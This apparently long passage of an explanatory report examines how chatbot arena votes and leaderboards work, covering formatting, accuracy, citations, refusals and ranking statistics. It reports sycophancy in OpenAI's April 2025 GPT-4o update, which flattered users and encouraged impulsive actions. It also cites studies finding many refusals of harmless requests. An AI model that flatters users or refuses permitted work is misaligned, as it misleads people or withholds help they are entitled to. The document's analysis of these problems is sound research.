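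Formatting can also help people read. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped learners, on average, remember and apply more of the material. The learners were studying teaching materials, while arena visitors are choosing between two answers, but both have to find the main point on a page.

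Length raises a similar problem. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and more accurate. If so, controlling for length penalises a model for showing its work. In RSI Arena, the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained a second model after receiving the votes on its first. The median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and even with style control the model's deficit against NVIDIA's own version shrank from 207 points to 35. The 61-token answers had probably left out things that people wanted. A single length coefficient may also fail to capture the full penalty for such short answers. Across all ten agents, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes on benchmarks.

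Presentation may matter most when answers are otherwise similar. In *VisionArena* (2024), a study of an arena for questions about images, controlling for style strongly affected the captioning ranking. Captioning also had the smallest share of "both bad" votes, and the researchers suggest that people choose by style when both descriptions are reasonable. If so, style would matter more as models improve. The French data do not clearly support this, since bold text was more strongly associated with winning among the lowest-rated models than among the highest-rated.

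Which ranking is more useful depends partly on what the reader wants a model for. Someone choosing a chat assistant will read its answers every day and may reasonably prefer a clear layout. A programmer whose software will process the output has no use for bold text. Neither ranking directly measures what the programmer needs, but the adjusted one at least discounts formatting.

### Experiments that hold the content fixed

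An experiment could separate the effect of formatting from the effects of other features that accompany it. An arena would prepare formatted and plain versions of the same answer, with identical wording, and randomly choose which one each voter sees. Any difference in win rate would be due to the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, but Arena described its later work on sentiment as observational. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues called for such an experiment on formatting. They predict that adding or removing formatting would change more votes in single-turn battles than in longer conversations.

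*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes a small study outside the arenas, in which two people compared 30 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had equivalent content, but one was in markdown and the other in plain prose. The two people chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, which is compatible with no preference and also with one large enough to reorder a leaderboard. One person chose markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in half, and they agreed on only 53%. One of them was Soumik, who had designed the study. Four of the five AI judges that saw the same pairs chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, so results from AI judges can't replace results from people.

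In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features one at a time. For three of them, including list formatting and length, they took questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that it had rewritten both answers in the pair. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided which answer won.

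People must usually have preferred lists, because automated judges chose the list version in 89.5% of cases, and reward models (which predict human preferences) disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. Unlike the models, people did not prefer jargon or vague claims. Across the five features, answers with more of a feature got slightly fewer human votes, so padding an answer is not a dependable way to please people. Longer answers do win most arena battles, but much of that advantage may come from what the extra words contain.

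Other experiments have found that appearances can mislead people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and others in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers, which raises the separate question of whether voters notice mistakes.

The findings on lists and markdown are hard to reconcile, and the studies are too small and too different from one another to show why. Turning prose into a list changes the sentences as well as the layout, and none of the judges in these studies were arena visitors asking their own questions. A trial on a live arena would remove both problems, but a vote for the formatted version would not show whether the formatting had helped the voter or only impressed them. Researchers would also have to test what voters understood,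 for example by asking each one a question about the answer they had just read.

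## Do votes reward correct and safe answers?

A wrong answer can win an arena vote because the voter missed the mistake, or because the voter noticed it and still preferred the answer. Both count as the same win in the ranking. Refusals are obvious to voters, so the main question is whether voters penalize them even when they are justified.

### Catching a mistake

People tend to ask questions whose answers they don't know. When two models disagree about the safe dose of a medicine, for example, the voter has to look it up or guess, and few volunteers will spend several minutes checking carefully. Voters also face no penalty for a careless vote. If the advice turns out to be bad, they find out after their vote has been counted in the ranking.

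Some results are easier to check on the spot. If two models write code for a web page and the site runs both versions, the voter can see that one page is blank and click the buttons on the other. But this only tests what the voter can see. A page can work in the voter's browser and still store users' passwords without protection.

Mathematics falls in between, because voters can check an answer with some work. Jung and colleagues took 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer from their 2025 Arena data and had two language models mark the responses. The models agreed on 2,143 battles. In 23% of those, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties. Voters made mistakes mostly on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

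Errors like these reduce the rating lead a model gains from being more accurate. Suppose model A answers 90% of such questions correctly and model B 80%, their mistakes are independent, and voters split evenly when both are right or both are wrong. A alone is right on 18% of the questions, and B alone on 8%. If voters always recognised the right answer, A's expected score would be 55%, a lead of 35 rating points. If they choose it 74% of the time, A's score falls to 52.4%, a lead of 17 points. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text was also worth about 17 points.

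Audits of other kinds of prompt give very different error rates. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. The examples are convincing, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes or who judged them, and a disagreement could mean only that one side called a tie. The company also has a competing product, Antidote, in which experts grade answers in their own fields.

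*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of an arena for models that search the web, reports a smaller check. Three experts judged 100 battles. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Experts and voters agreed more often in the 2024 check on Chatbot Arena, though the prompts were different and the models were probably further apart in quality.

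### Citations that voters don't open

Citations ought to make answers easier to check, since voters can follow the links. Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on the Chatbot Arena site and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. Answers with more citations won more often.

To test whether the quality of citations affected votes, Miroyan and colleagues examined about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the web page it cited, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of supporting, contradicting and irrelevant citations to the Bradley-Terry regression, just as style control adds length.

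The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If these are read like the style coefficients, a one-standard-deviation lead corresponds to about 33% and 31% higher odds of winning, respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of a citation without checking what it led to. But the analysis is correlational, and a thorough answer can include more citations of every kind, so some of the advantage may have come from the rest of the answer.

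Another part of the study suggests that voters can recognise better information without seeing citations. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations. Neither version had a clear lead over 544 battles, but voters preferred the one with search when they had asked for a fact. Its answers typically contained more exact dates, figures and names. Those details may well have been correct, but they could also impress a voter who didn't know whether they were.

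Experts with access to the sources seem to treat citations differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where researchers ask about scientific literature. Both models receive the same retrieved papers and answer in plain text, which limits the influence of formatting. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 12,249 votes from this arena, cast by 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while spreading the citations over more sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, expert judges also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

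Expertise may explain the contrast with Search Arena, but the task may too. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform, ScienceArena, the number of citations nearly determined the votes on literature reviews, even when the answer with fewer citations was more selective. A literature review is partly meant to cover its field, so counting references is a more sensible shortcut for judging one than for judging an answer about opening hours.

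### How much accuracy counts

Voters are far from indifferent to accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy, length, formatting, tone and the model's identity each affected the vote. Accuracy mattered most. Their estimates imply the following for an average voter who does not reject both answers:

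| Accuracy score of the weaker answer | Chance that an otherwise identical answer scoring 10 wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Voters usually reject a badly wrong answer, but a moderate flaw only slightly lowers an answer's chance of winning. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, which is more often than a perfect answer beats one scored 7.

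This pattern would appear if voters missed small errors or if they noticed them and did not mind, and we can't tell from the votes which happened. The accuracy scores are also uncertain. When a second AI judge scored a sample of answers, its scores fell into the same group (low, middle or high) as the first judge's about 81% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over middling answers, so part of the weak response to moderate flaws may be due to errors by the judge.

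Voters also differ in how much they care about accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of voters gave it no weight. This estimate assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When they dropped that assumption, a model in which 10% of voters mildly preferred inaccuracy fit the data equally well.

People sometimes vote for answers that contain factual errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations in which people had chosen between AI answers. Only 12 of the responses it identified made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Two people picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, and users did not always notice them. Another user, who had asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, regarded the factually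 correct replies as propaganda, so more time to check would probably not have changed that person's vote.

### What a refusal costs

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated two main kinds of refusal in 49,938 single-turn Chatbot Arena battles. In an ethical refusal, the model treats the request as harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it lacks the information or ability to answer, for example when someone asks for today's gold price and it has no live data. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which reached 88% accuracy on unseen responses. He also counted disclaimers, where a model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

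| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after controlling for the models, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt. People may resent being told that their request is wrong more than being told that the model can't help. But the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests, and the comparison cannot fully adjust for that.

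Many of the ethical refusals may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation software, which flags potentially harmful text, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. These included requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. A voter who penalises a model for refusing to tell a harmless joke is giving useful feedback.

But refusals did badly on the flagged prompts too. They won 11% of those battles, and 15% when the prompt was flagged as illicit, compared with 7% on unflagged prompts. The software is only a rough guide to whether a refusal was justified, but models that declined requests for illegal help evidently won few votes for it. One reason is that only the person who made the request votes, and not anyone else a harmful answer might hurt.

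*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by varying the user's motive in a controlled study. Its 480 participants rated responses to requests with either benign or harmful motives. The way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the response, while the user's motive explained less than 0.1%. Participants judged the wording and helpfulness of the response, with little regard to whether the user deserved help. They reacted much better to general information that left out the details needed to act on it than to a flat refusal.

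Wording also mattered in the arena. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Longer refusals may include an explanation or an alternative. Models still often refuse on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal voters liked least. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested recent models and found that 70% of their refusals gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason and only 1% cited a lack of ability.

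When a model does not know the answer, a refusal can also be the most honest response. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) and least satisfied with refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but did not make up for the missing answer. If arena voters react similarly, a model that is unsure will get more votes by guessing than by refusing.

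Evidence from ordinary chat logs suggests that users do dislike refusals, but to varying degrees. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compares what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one, which can happen because a model's output is partly random. The comparison estimates the refusal's effect, provided the two groups don't differ in other ways. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Leaving a conversation is different from voting against a model, but this variation is a reason not to apply Pasch's figures to every model and audience.

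### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had used approval from users of its own product, rather than arena votes, to train the model and decide whether to release it. Both kinds of evidence measure whether people liked an answer when they read it.

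According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed several things, including the model's use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which trained the model to give more of the kinds of response that users rated highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

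Before release, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. The model then validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

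OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is weak evidence that approval ratings alone make a model sycophantic. It is much better evidence that user tests can miss sycophancy, since users liked the new model when they compared it with the old one. Arena voters make a similar comparison, usually after a single exchange, so they have even less opportunity to see what happens when someone takes the advice. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems like this even when user tests look good.

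### When preference is the right target

Arena researchers have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. Miroyan and colleagues state that they treat the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one. The user is often the best judge of what suits them, because nobody else knows exactly what the prompt was for. An expert who disagrees with a vote may have misunderstood the request.

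Many prompts have no correct answer. Only 19% of the prompts in Search Arena were requests to look up a fact. The rest were for things like recommendations, analysis and creative writing, where checking facts would not assess most of what people wanted. Jung and colleagues also examined prompts about political and historical disputes, where no answer key could settle which voters were right. In 81 battles with a clear winner where at least one answer took a side, answers that took a side won 54% and those that presented several viewpoints won 46%, a difference that could easily be chance.

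Compar:IA calls its result a preference ranking, so it is no flaw that the ranking doesn't measure truth, as long as nobody cites it as evidence of accuracy. But the label doesn't specify whose preferences the ranking describes. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate voters with different tastes, each of whom could use only one model for everything. For 53% of them, the best of ten models was different from the best model for the average voter. So the top-ranked model may be a poor choice even for a reader who cares only about preference.

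### Preference rankings and safety

A preference ranking can provide some information about safety. If a model often loses on harmless prompts that it refused, that is a sign it is too cautious. Votes on how refusals are worded can help a developer find wording that people accept. Voters also reject badly wrong answers, so a model that often gives such answers will struggle to reach the top.

However, caution somewhat lowers a model's overall rating. According to Pasch's figures, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. At a rough estimate, a model that refuses 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds would therefore lose a little under one percentage point of expected score, or about 6 rating points. That is roughly two places where neighbouring models are 3 points apart. The penalty is small, but a developer could recover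 those places by making the model refuse less, including on requests that it ought to refuse.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model how refusals affect which models people choose. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. A developer that tightens its rules may therefore lose some users with risky prompts to a competitor that doesn't.

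Replacing the voters with AI judges would introduce a different bias. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Neither group's approval establishes that a refusal was right. That requires a standard for which requests a model should refuse, applied by people who did not make the request.

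Even with such a standard, ordinary votes would reveal little about the most serious dangers. A model might give dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations, and the visitor who received it might be delighted. Or it might behave well unless someone tries to make it break its rules, which is why developers use red-teaming and measures such as attack success rates. A model with either weakness could still lead a preference ranking, far above a model with neither.

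## How many votes does it take to tell two models apart?

Even if every vote rewarded exactly the quality a reader cared about, a ranking could still be wrong by chance. The better of two models loses some battles, and in a small sample it may lose more than it wins. The number of votes needed to make this unlikely depends mainly on how far apart the models are.

### One pair of models

Suppose model A would win a share p of an endless series of battles against model B, ignoring ties. After n votes, A's observed share will differ somewhat from p. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one half, the standard error is about 5 percentage points after 100 votes and half a point after 10,000.

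By convention, a test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Two equal models would cross that line by luck 5% of the time. A real lead has to cross it reliably. For 80% power, which means detecting the lead four times in five, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors past the line, because chance pulls the observed share down by more than that only one time in five. So

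p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Arena's first-ranked model has a 58% win rate against its twentieth, so n is 7.84 × 0.2436 / 0.0064, or about 300 votes. A 10-point rating lead means a 51.4% win rate and takes about 9,500 votes to detect. A 2-point lead means a 50.3% win rate and takes about 237,000. For closely matched models, n is roughly 946,000 divided by the square of the rating gap, so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed.

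These figures count only votes that pick a winner. In the 2025 data that Jung and colleagues analysed, 27.5% of battles had no winner, so 300 decisive votes would take about 410 battles. Arena counts a tie as half a win instead of ignoring it, which changes the totals somewhat but not their scale.

Arena collects far fewer votes than this on most pairs, usually tens to hundreds according to Hays and colleagues. The smallest gap that a hundred votes can reliably reveal is nearly 100 points, but only about 56 points separated the first model from the twentieth.

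### Votes against shared opponents

Arena can still rank these models because the Bradley-Terry model also uses their battles with other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that two models can be ranked even if they have never been compared directly. The vote count Arena shows beside each model includes its battles against all opponents.

Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. After N evenly matched battles, the standard error of a model's rating is therefore about 347/√N points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 681/√N. This calculation assumes the opponents' ratings are known, but its results are close to Arena's published margins. In July 2026, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 had 7,252 votes and a margin of ±8, which matches the formula.

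Comparing two models this way involves an error in each rating, so indirect evidence is weaker than direct evidence. To match n direct votes, each model needs about 2n votes against other opponents:

| True lead in rating points | Leader's win rate | Direct votes between the pair | Or votes for each model against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 58.0% | 300 | 600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 4,700 |
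| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 76,000 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 | 473,000 |

In total, that is four indirect votes for every direct one. But the indirect votes also help compare each model with every other model on the board, so an arena can rank hundreds of models without thousands of votes on every pair. Models on Arena typically have thousands to tens of thousands of votes, so the site can separate models about 10 points apart once both have been listed for a while, but it is unlikely to separate models 2 points apart.

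Some battles also give a site more information than others. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses an approximation in which each vote adds p(1 − p) to the information about a model's strength, where p is the model's chance of winning. An even battle adds 0.25, while a battle with a 90% favourite adds only 0.09. A new model therefore gets a precise rating after fewer votes if the software pairs it with opponents of similar strength.

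In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 to test whether indirect evidence gives the right answer. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they compared the odds in direct battles with the odds implied by each model's battles against those opponents. For unrelated models the two agreed closely, with the direct log-odds rising by 0.99 for each rise of 1 in the implied log-odds. The direct log-odds rose by 1.28 for two versions of the same model and by 1.23 for two sizes of the same generation.

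Indirect votes understate the differences between closely related models. Llama 3 70B's results against shared opponents implied that it would beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles. This is probably because related models share most of their strengths and flaws, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one. If the overall ratings imply a 55% win rate and the true rate is 57%, the developer needs about 400 direct votes instead of 780.

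The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties, since related models also tie more often. In the researchers' main analysis, which drops ties, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. When ties counted as half a win, as on Arena, they were 1.19 times as decisive.

### The top of the board in September 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings, gives these figures for the text leaderboard in the week ending 6 September:

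| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |

The ± figures give 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected new random votes and recalculated the intervals, about 95% of them would contain the true rating.

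Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 points in favour of Opus to 8 points in favour of Fable. Fable's win rate in battles between them would be between 49.4% and 51.2%. The ratings were too close to show which model voters preferred, but they ruled out a difference that most people would notice.

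Waiting for more votes would not have settled the comparison. Fable 5 had gained about 20,000 votes in the previous eight weeks, and at that rate it would have needed over three more years to reach the 473,000 votes in the earlier table. By 22 November, five models that had not been in September's top ten ranked above both models.

A new model's rank can be very uncertain. Fable 5.1 was in third place, but its rating could have been anywhere from 1493 to 1515. Arena expresses this uncertainty as a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose rating intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. By that rule, Fable 5.1 could have ranked anywhere from first to at least eleventh, and the leader could have been sixth or lower.

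A rank also hides the distance between models and depends on which others are present. On the November board, according to IT之家, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to eighth in a week after two newly listed models entered above it. Every established model from fourth to tenth place fell by exactly the number of newcomers above it, so the drops aren't evidence that any of them got worse. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth. The ratings and intervals would have shown readers that the order of those four models was close to arbitrary.

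An arena does sometimes settle first place. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated the plausible ranks of 45 models from Arena's 2025 data. Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's o3 by 44 points, and its only plausible rank was first, while o3 could have been anywhere from second to seventh.

Neuhof and Benjamini's method also requires stronger evidence when a rank depends on more comparisons. Placing one model among 45 means comparing it with 44 others. If all of them were equally good and each test had a 5% error rate, about two tests would show a difference by chance. Their ranges were the same as Arena's for about half the models and wider for the rest. For example, Arena's range for Claude Sonnet 4 was 27th to 32nd, and theirs was 25th to 35th.

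### When two votes decide first place

A close ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They could not try every set, since even a few thousand votes have too many combinations.

Instead, they calculated an influence score for each vote, which estimates how much the gap between two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. They sorted the votes by score, removed the ones that most favoured the higher-ranked model, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order changed. This method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order, so its results are an upper limit on the number required.

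Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have more influence because the change in a rating depends on the gap between the expected and actual results. A model with a 90% chance of winning loses more points from a defeat than a model with a 50% chance.

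Still, two votes hardly move a rating based on thousands. If a model has 5,000 votes from evenly matched battles and one more from a battle it lost despite a 90% chance of winning, removing that defeat would raise its rating by about an eighth of a point. So two votes can change first place only if the leaders are nearly tied, and the finding is best read as evidence that these two were. Separating two models a quarter of a point apart would take about 15 million votes on battles between them.

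The researchers ran the same check on other datasets:

| Dataset | Judges | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
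| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None (match results) | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, that test skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions and the expert judges made its ranking more robust. This is plausible because questions designed to separate models should produce larger gaps between them, and experts should make fewer careless choices.

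But the comparison can't show that experts or better questions were the cause. MT-bench ranks only six models, and the researchers found that sensitivity depends on how close the ratings are. The basketball results also count against the idea that poor judging is the main problem. The score decides who wins a basketball game, yet removing 0.02% of the games changed the top team. MT-bench was also fairly robust even with an AI judge.

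This sensitivity differs from sampling error. A confidence interval estimates how much a rating would vary if Arena collected a new random set of votes, whereas Huang and colleagues kept one set and deliberately removed the votes that mattered most. When they removed votes at random, Chatbot Arena's leader stayed in place in 77 of 100 trials, even though each trial dropped 1% of the data, or about 575 votes. On every other dataset, the leader stayed in place in all 100 trials.

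A ranking can therefore be statistically sound and still depend on a few votes. Even when the researchers treated models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, removing 29 votes was enough to bring another model into the tie for first on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied a stricter standard, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake a higher-ranked one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. That took about 13 times as many changes on average as only reversing their order.

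The worst case matters when a site has to decide which votes to exclude. Two reasonable rules for filtering out suspicious votes may differ on only a few dozen, and the choice between them could decide which model ranks first. The influential votes are also worth inspecting, because an upset may come from a broken response or a misclick.

### Repeated voters and uneven prompts

The sample-size formula assumes that votes are independent, but many come from the same people. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes in their Chatbot Arena data. By their figures, these identifiers averaged around 60 votes each, and the rest two or three. The identifiers are network-based, so one may cover a whole office, and one person may have several.

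Sixty votes from someone who always prefers short answers tell a site less about the public than one vote from each of 60 people. If r is the average correlation between the votes of one person, m votes from that person are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.05, 60 votes are worth about 15. Even if that person votes forever, the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 20. The correlation on Arena may be higher or lower than in this example. Outsiders often cannot estimate it, because some releases of Arena data, including the one that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses, do not identify voters.

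Indirect evidence suggests that votes are not fully independent. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of results around their statistical model's predictions was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce in the 2024 data, and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. Repeated voters could cause this, but so could changes over time or quirks of particular pairs that the statistical model misses. If dependence between votes caused all the excess variance, the sample sizes above would have to rise by the same factors. Using the 2024 factor, the 300 votes for a 58% win rate would become about 510.

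More votes cannot correct an uneven mix of prompts either. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of programming prompts and 45% of everything else. If 30% of prompts concern programming, A wins 49.5% overall and ranks below B. If 40% do, A wins 51% and ranks above B. With enough votes, a site could measure either average almost perfectly, but a programmer or a novelist still couldn't use it to decide which model to choose.

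Neuhof and Benjamini make the same distinction in their statistics. A confidence interval for a model's rank on one task narrows as data accumulate, but a prediction interval for its rank on a new task may stay wide however much data there is, because the model may really be better at some tasks than others.

### Circular preferences

More votes cannot resolve circular preferences either, because no single scale can represent them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the problem to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which a group's preferences are circular even though each voter's are consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

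With equal votes on each pair, all three models get the same rating, so the predicted win rate is 50% for every pair, although one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. A million more votes would narrow the uncertainty around the 50% prediction without correcting it.

The ranking can go wrong even without a cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example where A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins about 120 battles and B about 128. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ratings follow total wins, so B ranks first even though most voters prefer A to B.

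The same study looked for circular preferences in Chatbot Arena's 57,477-vote dataset. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The researchers split the variation in win rates into a part that a single scale could explain and a circular remainder, which made up 4.2%. Chance alone would produce some circularity, so they also simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The circular part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

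Circular preferences therefore seem real but small, and a single scale explains most of the pattern in these votes. The study links them to limited attention, since voters may notice the differences between some pairs more easily than others. It does not establish that cause, and combining voters with different tastes, or prompts on different subjects, can produce the same result, as in Condorcet's example.

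### Rising standards

Adding older votes to newer ones increases the sample, but voters' standards may have risen since. Chen and colleagues had to rule out other explanations before attributing the monthly rise of 1.71 percentage points in "both are bad" votes to stricter voters.

The researchers began by excluding 23 models whose names could refer to changing software, such as a product that its developer updates without renaming. That left 106 fixed models, which were either dated versions from developers or open models with published weights. They then estimated this regression:

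"both are bad" vote = pair effect + β × months since May 2023 + error

The pair effect absorbs everything constant about the two models, including how often their answers are poor, so β measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. The estimate of β was 1.71, with a standard error of 0.18 that allowed for events affecting all votes in a given week. The rise was large, given that an average of 17.1% of votes rejected both answers.

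To account for the possibility that people had started asking harder questions, the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts, which reduced the estimate only to 1.63. Developers could have changed how they ran the same model, but the rise also appeared among open models and among models whose answers stayed about the same length. Arena also changed its voting page 56 times during the period. Estimates based only on the trend between those changes ranged from 1.03 to 2.61, depending on how many changes the researchers took into account.

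New voters could also have been harsher than the ones they replaced. When the researchers compared each identifier with itself over time, the rise was 1.90 points a month. It was 2.30 points when the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, though that estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also stricter the later they arrived. The chance that a person's first recorded vote would reject both answers rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. People had probably become used to better AI before they reached the site, but higher standards and closer reading would look the same in the data.

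The stronger model's share of decisive votes was steady in 2024, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points for the total change from January to August. The share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.
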